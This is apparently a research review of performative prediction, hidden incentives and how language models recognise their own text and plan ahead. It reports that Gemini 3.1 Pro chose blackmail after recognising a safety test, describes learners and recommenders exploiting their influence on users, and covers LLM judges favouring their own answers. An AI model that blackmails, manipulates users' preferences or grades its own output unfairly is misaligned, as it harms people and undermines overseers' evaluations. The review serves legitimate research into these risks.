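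Let D(θ) be the data that result when people use a model with parameters θ. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties one might want a model to have. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on D(θ), so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if its loss on D(θ) is at least as low as any other model's loss on the data that other model would produce. Repeated retraining is enough to find a stable model, but finding an optimal one requires learning how the data change with the model.

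A version of their biased-coin example shows the difference. Suppose a website forecasts whether Rosa's, a restaurant, will be full on Friday. When the forecast is 50%, Rosa's fills up 60% of the time. People like a busy restaurant, so each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the true chance by 3 points. A model trained on Fridays with the 50% forecast will forecast 60%, and Rosa's will then be full 63% of the time. After more rounds of retraining, the forecast and the true chance settle at about 64.3%, where the forecast is perfectly calibrated and also partly self-fulfilling.

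A forecast of 75% would score better than the 64.3% that retraining settles on. The true chance would then be only 67.5%, but the higher forecast would make the outcome less uncertain, and the expected squared error would fall from about 0.230 to 0.225. Retraining would not stay at this forecast. If the website started at 75%, the next model would fit the observed 67.5%, and further rounds would bring the forecast back to 64.3%. The training data therefore includes the effects of the forecast, but training doesn't reward the model for exploiting them.

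This also means that accuracy after release is poor evidence that a model understands its influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data while making predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. Stable models can also perform very badly. In one example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that look for stable models converge, for a certain range of effect strengths, on the model with the highest possible loss when its influence on the data is taken into account.

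Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends this to strong influence, assuming that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. If a platform's display ranking accounts for 90% of clicks and item quality for 10%, repeated retraining still ends up tracking quality. With stronger feedback, something such as a penalty on large values must also limit the size of the predictions.

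Hardt applies the same idea to language models. Suppose a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text. Each round multiplies the gap between the model's probabilities and those of human writers by λ. If 90% of the text comes from the model, the gap falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If each round instead adds the same 90:10 mix to a pool that keeps all the old data and began about as large as one round's additions, the same reduction takes more than ten billion rounds. If all the text comes from the model, its probabilities don't change on average, just as the pushes on q cancelled in the two-token example.

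Hardt's analysis assumes unlimited data that each model fits perfectly, so it leaves out the sampling errors that can degrade models trained on their own text. It also treats the fresh human text as unaffected by the model, but people who followed the chatbot's advice may write some of the new reviews of Rosa's. Still, retraining doesn't require the model to represent which part of the data it caused in either the forecasting example or the language-model analysis.

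### Language models as active inference agents

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) expect that a tighter feedback loop between a model's outputs and its training data would lead the model to represent its influence more. They draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience and cognitive science that an organism reduces the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses both by revising its predictions and by acting on the world. For example, someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can change the expectation or put on a coat.

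On this account, a language model already perceives the world through training and acts on it through its output, which ends up on web pages, gives people plans to carry out and ideas to pick up, and is used by other software. But the model mostly can't perceive the results of its actions. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways for developers to provide this feedback, each more direct than the one before: training the next model on published outputs, fine-tuning on users' conversations, and updating a model continuously from its outputs and users' responses. They predict that this feedback will make models more self-aware and lead them to change the world to fit their predictions, even if no developer intends this.

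One argument about self-awareness uses a thought experiment in which a person sees the pictures from dozens of security cameras and must work out which one shows them. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but waving a hand and watching for the movement would help much more. A base model can learn facts about language models from its training text, which is like knowing the hair colour, but it has never acted and observed the result, which is like waving.

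The person in front of the cameras can recognize their own wave because they know when they waved and see the wave at once. A new model that trains on its predecessor's text has no record of having written it, and the text may carry no label. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by requiring successive models to be similar enough to identify with one another. Continuous updating would put a model in a situation much closer to the person's.

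Their prediction about changing the world has the same problem as the forecasting example, because retraining a model on data that includes the effects of its forecasts doesn't necessarily teach it to exploit those effects. But retraining can favour influential text in a simpler way, through copying. Suppose a model explains a formula in two ways equally often, and people repost one version twice as often as the other. If the next model trains only on the reposts, it will produce the popular version with odds of 2 to 1, and if this repeats, the odds after five rounds are 32 to 1. The process selects for text that people copy, which may not be easy to predict. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a loop in which the outputs also change users' preferences, which then determine which outputs the next model trains on.

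### Experiments on hidden incentives

Whether a system exploits its influence depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the feedback loop. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using systems far smaller than any language model. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. An algorithm has an incentive to cause this shift if doing so would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm wouldn't learn to cause the shift even with unlimited capacity and training. In the two-token example, the network's own samples create an incentive to write 0, which is hidden under the ordinary update.

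In one of their tests, the learner guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the noise in the other disappears on the next step. Guessing that high adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never guessed that high.

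Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They left the loss unchanged, but large populations often learned to guess high. An outer process that copies whole learners can reward a learner for having made its environment easier, even when the learner's own updates can't.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by ½ in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Constant cooperation yields 0 per round, and constant defection yields −½. The researchers set the learners to maximise only the current reward, so a learner that ignores the future should defect. Ordinary policy-gradient learners defected, but populations of them often came to cooperate.

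Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, sometimes failed even without a population. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The learner mostly repeats its last move, so when it cooperates, it has usually just cooperated on the previous move too, and rewards are higher then. Its reward estimate for the current move therefore includes reward that the previous move produced. This is close to self-delusion, because the learner's current move serves as evidence about its previous one.

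These failures are weak evidence about what the trained systems represent. The Q-learner stores two numbers, one for each action, and the policy-gradient learner stores one. Neither has room for a model of itself, yet both can end up behaving as if they were investing in their own future. The tests show which behavior a training method reinforces, whether that behavior earns reward or is wrongly credited with it.

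Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic, and readers used the service less if the top article didn't suit them. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit its influence. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that others benefited from their actions, worked well as a remedy in the two small tests but not in the recommender.

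Developers of language models run an outer selection process when they train several models and keep the best. Influence over readers can help a model get selected if developers compare the models on how users react, but not if they compare them on a fixed set of documents.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a 2023 post by one of the people who designed the tests, proposes giving the prisoner's dilemma to pretrained language models but reports no results. The tests are hard to apply to these models because they were designed to evaluate learning algorithms, whereas a pretrained model has already been trained and needs some way to find out what the goal is. A prompt could state the goal, but then the result might depend on the wording. Alternatively, researchers could fine-tune the model in the game with rewards for the current round only. According to the post,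 if the model still learned to cooperate with its future self, that would be fairly strong evidence that it is malign.

That seems too strong, given that a Q-learner with two numbers can fail in the same way. Supporting it would at least require showing that the same fine-tuning makes an untrained network defect. A reader of the post also objects that a language model might cooperate because it is imitating people who plan ahead. The reply suggests testing in an invented language, far enough from the training text that simple imitation wouldn't carry over.

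The coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues is a looser test of the same thing. The base model typically gave even odds, which is what consequence-blind training should produce.

### Representation without a reward

None of this proves that a base model lacks a representation of its influence. Training selects for what lowers the loss, but it doesn't remove everything else. Networks also often apply what they have learned to situations absent from training.

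A network that predicts human text well has to represent authors as causes. Authors influence what readers do, as when a critic's review fills a trattoria, and they also constrain what they themselves write next. For example, an essay that announces three objections usually goes on to give three. When the network generates text, it is the author, so what it has learned about authors is roughly true of it. It may or may not apply that knowledge to itself. Predictive training never rewards it for doing so, and never directly penalises it either, because the network doesn't read its own output during this training. The only pressure against making the connection is that a useless representation takes up capacity.

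*How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that a training goal that ignores the consequences of a model's predictions doesn't guarantee a model that ignores them. The essay also says that larger base models often notice they are generating text, though several commenters doubted this.

Base models do have one internal quantity that refers to their own earlier predictions, namely surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that activations in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B track it. This is presumably useful for reading other people's text, because a surprising word suggests that the next one will be hard to predict too. It also affects generation. At a low sampling temperature, which favours likely tokens, the base model's output entropy fell as the text went on. At a high temperature it rose, and at the neutral setting it stayed roughly flat. So something the network learned from human text responds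 to how its output is sampled. Predictable text by someone else might have the same effect, though, and this base model was no more confident after its own text than after another model's.

Model-written text in the corpus could reward a network for drawing on its own dispositions, since these are a good guide to what an earlier, similar model wrote. One commenter on the essay compares this to predicting a clone by asking what you would do yourself. Predicting such text still would not reward the network for representing the effects of its own words.

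The 2026 essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* develops the active inference view and proposes that a model can come to represent itself by representing what others think of it. For example, a chess player who has left a piece undefended may move quickly and casually so that the opponent won't look for the mistake, which requires the player to represent what the opponent thinks of the player. The essay argues that post-training puts language models in a similar position, because they must represent what users expect from the assistant in order to please them.

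The essay then defines actions and goals without mentioning reward. An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal, because it doesn't depend on the predictor's actions. "I will be hydrated" also fits the simple definition of an action, so the essay restricts actions to the smallest set of such beliefs through which all the others affect the world. A system that had actions in this sense would have a causal self-model, since it would represent its own beliefs as causes of what happens.

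The essay offers no experiment that looks for such beliefs inside a model. Its main example comes from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which behaved unethically about a quarter of the time even when it thought it was being evaluated. In one case it recognised a safety test that invited blackmail and chose blackmail because it fitted the scenario. The essay interprets this as a predictor completing the most coherent story. That may be right, but a model can complete a story without representing that its own output affects anything, and Gemini may also have reasoned that nothing it did in a test would cause harm. The essay attributes the pressure toward self-representation to post-training and to the software that lets models act. Its argument, even if correct, therefore does not rebut the case against any such pressure in pretraining on human text.

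## Recognising one's own text

The claim in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* that larger base models often notice they are generating text is based on personal experience, and other users of base models report the same. One sceptic would be very surprised if a model wrote that it was a language model without a prompt telling it what it is or a person steering it towards saying so. Someone else had seen a model do this but was not allowed to share its outputs. They expected the behaviour to continue in an experiment that picked continuations at random, which the sceptic said would be convincing. Another objection was that pretraining penalises a model for claiming to be a language model, unless the corpus contains such claims.

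That objection is weaker than it looks, because pretraining penalises the claim only where it would be a bad prediction of a training document. Pretraining doesn't determine what a model will write after a passage unlike anything in the corpus, and a model can produce such passages itself. In the mechanism the essay proposes, generated text drifts away from the training distribution, and a good enough predictor can distinguish it from training text.

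Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* gives examples from GPT-3. In a story set in Victorian times, a character takes out a cell phone. GPT-3 continues the text as if a person had written it, and a person who wrote that would probably be describing a dream or a simulation, so the characters begin to discuss whether their world is real. Another common mistake was repeating the same sentence endlessly. GPT-3's training text included discussions of GPT-2 that quoted such loops, so GPT-3 sometimes followed a loop with the remark that a language model had produced the text. The remark was true, but to make it GPT-3 needed only to have learned that loops tend to appear on pages about language models. The most striking example, a Harry Potter story about a book whose characters exist only on its pages, is poor evidence because janus chose it from many branching continuations.

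Another proposed mechanism is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A base model continuing "The prime factors of 82357328 are:" has to write a number immediately and will probably get it wrong, but it may be able to recognise the mistake afterwards. Many documents put the hard part first. A paper, for example, opens with an abstract, which scientists write after doing the research but a model has to write before it has any results to report. The resulting mistakes are unusual in human writing, so a model that detects them may start producing text like the machine-written text in its corpus, some of which people shared because it sounded self-aware.

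A third possible route to self-recognition, proposed by janus, is author identification. This skill improved sharply between the older model davinci-002 and GPT-4's base model, which gave the correct author about 66 times as much probability for one forum comment and 576 times as much for another. *implications of predicting the next token* adds that training on a corpus containing model-written text rewards a network for recognising such text, because the network can use its own dispositions as a shortcut to predicting the text only if it recognises it.

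### How often models write about themselves

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) counts first-person statements about being an AI in the output of small models with public training data, using prompts mostly about consciousness and inner life. Pythia-410M, whose corpus predates widespread chatbot transcripts, produced 62 such statements in 42,500 continuations (0.15%). On inspection, all 62 were accidental. The base version of OLMo 2 1B, whose corpus includes chatbot transcripts, produced 765 during training, 74% of them in response to prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. It rarely made such statements when the prompt simply posed the question; the rate was then 0.8%.

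The rate rose from 1.8% in the final base model to 31.1% after supervised fine-tuning, and reached 33.8% in the finished assistant. The training text explains much of the jump. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's corpus of 383 billion tokens. It occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo's pretraining corpus, but about 2,664 times per billion in the fine-tuning data.

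*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight base models of 1 to 9 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. It tested the tuned models with and without the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the outputs for self-reference on a scale from 0 to 2.

| | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference when the prompt invites it | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
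| Self-reference when the model may write anything | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Outputs disclaiming feelings or abilities | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Outputs claiming feelings or experiences | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The second row is closest to what users of base models describe, and in that row base models almost never referred to themselves. This doesn't refute the users' reports, which concern much larger models and often long sessions, whereas Maczan's outputs stopped at 500 tokens. But it shows that predictive training doesn't generally produce the behaviour.

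Formatting affects the rate of first-person AI statements about as much as training does. Without the chat template, the finished OLMo assistant's rate fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Maczan also added one direction to the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a tuned model, which raised its rate of disclaimers without the template from 52% to 75%, the same as with the template. Such statements are therefore poor evidence that a model has detected anything about its situation.

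### Asking a model what it wrote

A model can write "I am a language model" without recognising any text as its own. A loop of repeated sentences might show that a machine wrote a passage, but not which machine. A model could also respond differently to its own text without ever mentioning it.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) defines self-recognition as attributing authorship from statistical regularities alone, without any memory of writing the text. Studies have tested this by showing a model some text and asking whether it wrote it, but their results disagree. According to the review in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Panickssery and colleagues found some ability to recognise one's own text, and Laine and colleagues found it in some models but not others. Davidson and colleagues found that models simply picked the answer they considered best. *Self-Generated Text Recognition*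 (2026) also reports that models tend to claim text they judge to be better, so a model that writes well can score well without recognising its own style.

Accuracy alone can also mislead. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models each contributed the same number of texts to a set, and each model was asked of every text whether it had written it. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time.

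### Measuring recognition without asking

In May 2026, Asvin G. and Lindsey had models read text and measured their output entropy after each token. If a model treats its own text differently from other text, its confidence may show this even if the model can't report it.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's predictions had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, the same as a prediction that gives one token 99.7% and another 0.3%. On web text without a chat template, the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to choosing among nearly six equally likely tokens. Web pages also differ from chat replies in subject, style and formatting, so authorship may not explain the whole gap.

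A better comparison used answers to the same 20 prompts, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "Tell me about the history of Rome." Five instruction-tuned models, all well behind today's frontier, wrote the answers: Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. Llama then read every answer as an Assistant turn, as a user turn and as plain text. It predicted its own answers more confidently than the others in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the Assistant turn. Summarising the results across models, Asvin G. and Lindsey put a model's entropy on its own text at a quarter to a third of its entropy on other text.

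When all five models read all five sets of answers as Assistant turns, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama simply wrote unusually predictable prose, the other models should also have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

Llama's base version showed no such preference, but it was reading the tuned Llama's answers rather than its own writing. The result therefore mainly shows that the answers were not especially predictable to a closely related model. The OLMo experiment described below is a more direct test because the base model read its own text.

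The effect also depended on model size. Models of about 2 billion parameters were no more confident on their own text than on the five larger models' answers, and sometimes slightly less. The advantage for their own text grew through the 8- and 30-billion classes and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. However, the small models' text was compared with answers from much larger models. If those answers were more fluent and therefore easier to predict, the comparison could have masked a small advantage.

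### Recognition without practice

Asvin G. and Lindsey followed the effect as it appeared during the training of OLMo-3 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage. The base model was about as confident on other models' text as on its own. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model was more confident on its own text in the Assistant turn, but less confident on it in a user turn or in plain text. After direct preference optimization (DPO), it was more confident on its own text in all three formats. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards then widened the gap, most of all outside the Assistant turn.

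The advantage was present before reinforcement learning began, even though SFT and DPO typically use replies prepared in advance. This may seem unexpected, because a model can hardly learn what its own text is like, or gain anything from recognising it, without encountering it.

Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest how SFT could give a model an advantage on its own text without rewarding recognition. Post-training usually trains only the Assistant's turns, which makes the model more confident there. Text sampled from a confident model contains few surprises, and networks already learn in pretraining that unsurprising text tends to continue in an unsurprising way. The model's own text therefore makes it more confident still. This would explain why the advantage first appeared only in the Assistant turn, but not why DPO extended it to the other formats. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that DPO may have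 done so because it trains on preferences rather than on accurate prediction.

### From surprise to confidence

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested the link between surprise and confidence by appending one token to a fixed context and measuring how the entropy of the next prediction changed. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the most likely to much less likely ones.

Let H be the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it, and S the surprise of the token, which is its negative log-probability. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals H. A token therefore carries excess surprise only if S is greater than H. The measured changes roughly fit a straight line:

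(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The slope a measures how strongly the model reacts to excess surprise. It was similar for the base model on web text and for the tuned model both on web text and in chat format. The intercept β is the relative change after a token exactly as surprising as expected. It was near zero on web text for both models and strongly negative in chat format.

As an invented example, suppose a is 0.3, the intercept β is −0.3 in chat format and 0 elsewhere, and the current entropy is 1 nat. After a token with a surprise of 2 nats, the relative change outside chat is 0.3 × (2 − 1)/1 = 0.3, so the entropy rises to 1.3 nats. In chat format, the intercept cancels this increase and the entropy stays at 1 nat.

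| Surprise of the token (nats) | Next entropy outside chat | Next entropy in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 2.0 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The average surprise of a model's own tokens equals the entropy of its predictions, H, so in chat format its entropy can fall over its own text. Another writer's text contains more words to which the model assigns low probability, and their excess surprise offsets the fall. This would produce an advantage on the model's own text even if nothing in the network represented who wrote it.

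During low-temperature generation, the surprise of the sampled tokens is usually below H, so the slope also explains the fall in the base model's entropy described in the previous section.

The intercept is harder to interpret because the chat measurements all come from the start of the Assistant's reply, while the web measurements come from running text. A reply can open in many ways, and its first word may narrow the possibilities more than a word in the middle of a web page does. Entropy also can't keep falling by a fixed proportion over a long document, so one would expect an intercept near zero in running text. Part of the difference may therefore reflect the position in the text rather than the chat format.

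The steering experiments described earlier give better evidence that the model's representation of surprise affects its output. Output entropy fell when Asvin G. and Lindsey pushed the activations in the first 40 of Llama's 80 layers toward patterns typical of low surprise, and rose when they pushed them toward high surprise. The representation is therefore one cause of output entropy, though they did not establish how it changes the output or what else contributes.

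They also found a difference beyond the level of surprise. When the tuned Llama read web text, its activation patterns for surprise and entropy pointed in roughly the same directions as the base model's. When it wrote in chat, the patterns kept much of their shape but pointed in different directions. To test whether the chat format caused this, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the format but replaced the Assistant's turns with text from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The patterns for Qwen's text were still almost at right angles to those for Llama's own. The network's internal state thus depends on whose text fills the Assistant's turns. But Qwen-2.5-3B is a far smaller model, so the difference could reflect the quality or style of its text. The entropy patterns had also shown little effect on the output.

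### Which self the text belongs to

A model that recognises its own text could be recognising the network's output or the voice of the character the network plays. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by instructing all five models to answer as a pirate, and then as a scientist. Each model was still most confident on its own answers, so the effect doesn't require the usual Assistant voice.

They then had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write as eight different characters and read each set of texts while playing each character. Its entropy was lowest when the writing and reading characters matched, and lowest of all when both were the default Assistant. The pattern was much weaker in the base model.

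Llama was less confident on its own pirate text when it was playing a scientist, as one would expect if confidence depends on how likely the text is for the current character. A network that responded only to its own authorship would have treated all eight sets of text alike, because the same weights produced them. The Assistant's extra advantage suggests that the amount of training a character has received also affects confidence.

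This is mixed evidence for a causal self-model. The Assistant is the character whose words reach users, so a representation tied to the Assistant could help predict the effects of those words. But a model can learn to predict one character especially well without representing that character's words as its own actions.

### Familiar text and favoured text

These results may show only familiarity. A model's own text consists of tokens to which it assigned high probability, and such tokens make its next prediction more confident. "Recognition" would then mean only that the model responds to familiar text, as a thermostat responds to cold. The surprise mechanism, the effect of SFT and the persona results all fit this reading.

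The OLMo base model seems to be a counterexample, because its text also came from its own probabilities but gave it no advantage. However, the other texts in that comparison were polished answers from tuned models, which may be easy for a base model to predict. Its own text, sampled without post-training, could be less orderly. A more precise test would match texts from different sources by how surprising each token is to the model, then check whether the model is still more confident on its own text.

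The same dispute has arisen over self-preference. Developers often use language models to grade answers, and these judges tend to favour their own answers. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation based on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. They found that judges prefer low-perplexity text whoever wrote it, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

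Familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined nine open models and looked separately at the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, the judges still scored 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions. The programming score rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own. Recognising an output could make a judge prefer it, but the causation could also run the other way, because models tend to claim text they consider good.

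In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model judging medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. This held even for Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. The judges were not told which model had written each answer, and giving them the names reduced the bias by about 8%. If the judges had favoured answers because they knew them to be their own, the names should have increased the bias. The paper therefore describes the effect as an affinity for a model's own output rather than recognition.

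Names do affect models' judgments in other settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges gave the same text different scores depending on whether a label attributed it to them or to another model. Familiarity can't explain the difference, since the text was identical. The judges must have used the distinction between self and other, although they got it from the label and didn't have to infer it from the writing.

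### A direction for authorship

A model's explicit judgments are better evidence against the deflationary reading. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) had the model write summaries and continuations of existing texts. They later showed it texts one at a time, some its own and some by people, and asked whether it had written each one. The score below is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one, so guessing would score 50%.

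| Task | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of news articles (CNN) | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of varied texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The tuned model did better than chance on every task except the Wikipedia one. The base model was at chance throughout.

In the paired test, the tuned model had to tell its own continuation from a human one. Its own had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs, so it could have scored almost perfectly, and much higher than it did, by always choosing the less surprising text. But its choices had practically no correlation with perplexity (at most 0.16 in any comparison), so it wasn't judging authorship by the familiarity that the deflationary reading relies on.

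In some of the paired tests, the models' own texts were longer than the human ones. The base model picked up on length but attributed the longer text to someone else, while the tuned model correctly attributed it to itself. This suggests that the base model could already detect the difference, and that post-training taught it that its own texts tend to be longer.

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for this knowledge in the model's activations. They took 290 pairs of texts for which the tuned model had correctly judged who wrote each text, and subtracted its average activations for the human-written texts from those for its own. They also removed components related to merely answering "yes" or "A", or to using words such as "I" and "he". The result was a direction in activation space, which they call a vector.

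At suitable strengths, adding the vector at around layer 16 of the network's 32 always made the model claim to have written a text, regardless of who wrote it, and subtracting it always made the model deny having written it. For example, the model attributed an article about election lawsuits to a journalist without steering, but replied "I think that I wrote this!" when the vector was added. Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it did not just make the model say yes.

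Steering with a vector shows that it can change behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. One test of this reliance removed the vector from the activations while the model answered. Claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, whether or not the model had written the text. Another test added the vector only to the tokens of the text under judgment, not while the model answered. This also made the model more likely to claim the text, as if the text were in its own style.

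In both the base model and the tuned model, the early layers respond more strongly to text written by the tuned model, even when no prompt asks about authorship. The vector's activation starts to track the answer between layers 14 and 16, but only in the tuned model and only when role labels are present. Post-training seems to connect a style that the base model can already detect to the claim "I wrote this".

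These results are compatible with the entropy experiments because the two kinds of recognition seem to use separate mechanisms. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's reports on whether someone else had written the start of its reply did not depend on the patterns for surprise and entropy. A model can therefore represent authorship even if that representation isn't what makes it more confident on its own text.

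That representation may mean little more than "an AI assistant wrote this". The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. These are roughly the styles that post-training encourages and discourages. When Ackerman and Panickssery made all the texts the same length, Llama3-8b-Instruct could still tell its own writing from human writing, but it largely lost its ability to tell it from that of other tuned models.

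## Planned text and the difference between a forecast and an intention

A network may represent words it has not written yet, as well as recognise text it has already written. Representations of future words matter more for a causal self-model because they could help produce those words.

Suppose a regular customer at a restaurant always orders the carbonara. One day, the customer and the waiter both expect to hear "carbonara", but the customer says "cannelloni" by mistake. The waiter concludes that the expectation was wrong and writes down cannelloni, while the customer concludes that the word was wrong and corrects it. The waiter had a forecast, which represents what someone will probably say. The customer had an intention, which also represents a likely future but helps bring it about. The customer also uses the intention to judge whether the result was their own choice or a slip.

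Language models blur this distinction because a program samples each token from the network's own predictions, so a forecast of what the Assistant will say also causes the Assistant to say it. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses "intention" in roughly this sense, for the network's earlier prediction of the Assistant's next words. By that standard, a base model would have intentions whenever someone generated text with it. Showing that an internal state causes later text is therefore not enough to show that the network represents its own influence. The network must also use that state afterwards to judge whether the text was its own.

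### Preparing for later tokens

Predictive training can adjust an early computation to help with later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much this happens in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They distinguish two reasons why activations at one position might be useful later. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the present one. With "breadcrumbs", the computation that helps with the present token also happens to help later.

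Wu and colleagues devised a myopic version of training, in which the loss at later positions does not influence earlier computations. The network can still read its earlier activations, but it isn't trained to make them useful for later positions. The resulting increase in loss, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. A two-layer transformer received a random number x and a switch at every position. The correct answer was usually x, but with probability p the switch changed it to the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Such a small network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when needed. The sine of a number never helps with the answer at its own position, so computing it there is pure pre-caching.

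With ordinary training, the networks learned to do this even when p was 0.01 and any given sine had a 90% chance of never being useful. The loss, scaled by p, was 0.096 with ordinary training and 1.10 with myopic training. A network that always answered zero would have had a scaled loss of 1.26.

Natural text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design, and its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 when it could not read earlier positions. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that small language models rely mostly on breadcrumbs. In the Pythia family, pre-caching became more important as models grew from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. However, these runs started from models already trained in the ordinary way, so part of the gap between ordinary and myopic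 training may be due to disrupting what the models had learned.

All of these models were trained only on prediction, so pre-caching does not depend on post-training. But pre-caching is not the same as forecasting, because a stored sine is a value used to compute a later answer and doesn't represent any particular future token.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a network's activations reveal about later tokens before it produces the next one. In models trained on sequences from a formal grammar, the amount of information fell steadily for tokens further ahead. In models trained to find paths, it stayed comparatively high, whether they had learned to predict one token at a time or several. How far ahead a model looks thus depends on what it has to predict. Predictive training doesn't guarantee that a model will look ahead when the task requires it. Bachmann and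 Nagarajan describe such failures on star-shaped graphs.

### Predicting a reply from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested whether a model's activations contain information about its whole reply before it writes anything. They trained small probes on the activations after the model had read the prompt. In one task, the model continued the first sentence of a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and the probe was trained to predict which of four animals the model would choose. Other probes predicted the length of a reply, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, or the option a model would choose after explaining its reasoning.

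The researchers tested four tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, along with their base versions. The probes did better than chance on both kinds of model. Their predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values in the tuned models and more weakly in the base models.

These results are weaker evidence of planning than they may seem. A question about why oceans matter calls for a longer answer than a question about a date, and a probe could learn this from the question alone. The waiter at Rosa's could make the same kind of prediction about a stranger. The researchers also had the models always choose the most likely token, so the prompt determined the entire reply, and a powerful enough probe could have computed the reply from the prompt. Small probes did about as well as large ones, which makes it less likely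 that the probes computed the replies, but even a small probe could have learned what kind of answer a question calls for. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information they decoded influences what the models write.

The probes predicted reply length far better than the models did when asked for an estimate in tokens. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most of the tuned models did only slightly better. The models could not report the information about length that their activations contained.

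The probes' accuracy at predicting the animal, and whether an answer would be correct, fell in the middle of the reply and recovered towards the end. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that a model sketches the reply, then concentrates on local details, and finally returns to the plan. But a transformer can leave information at an early position and read it later, so the dip doesn't necessarily mean the plan has faded.

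### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyme is a better test because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

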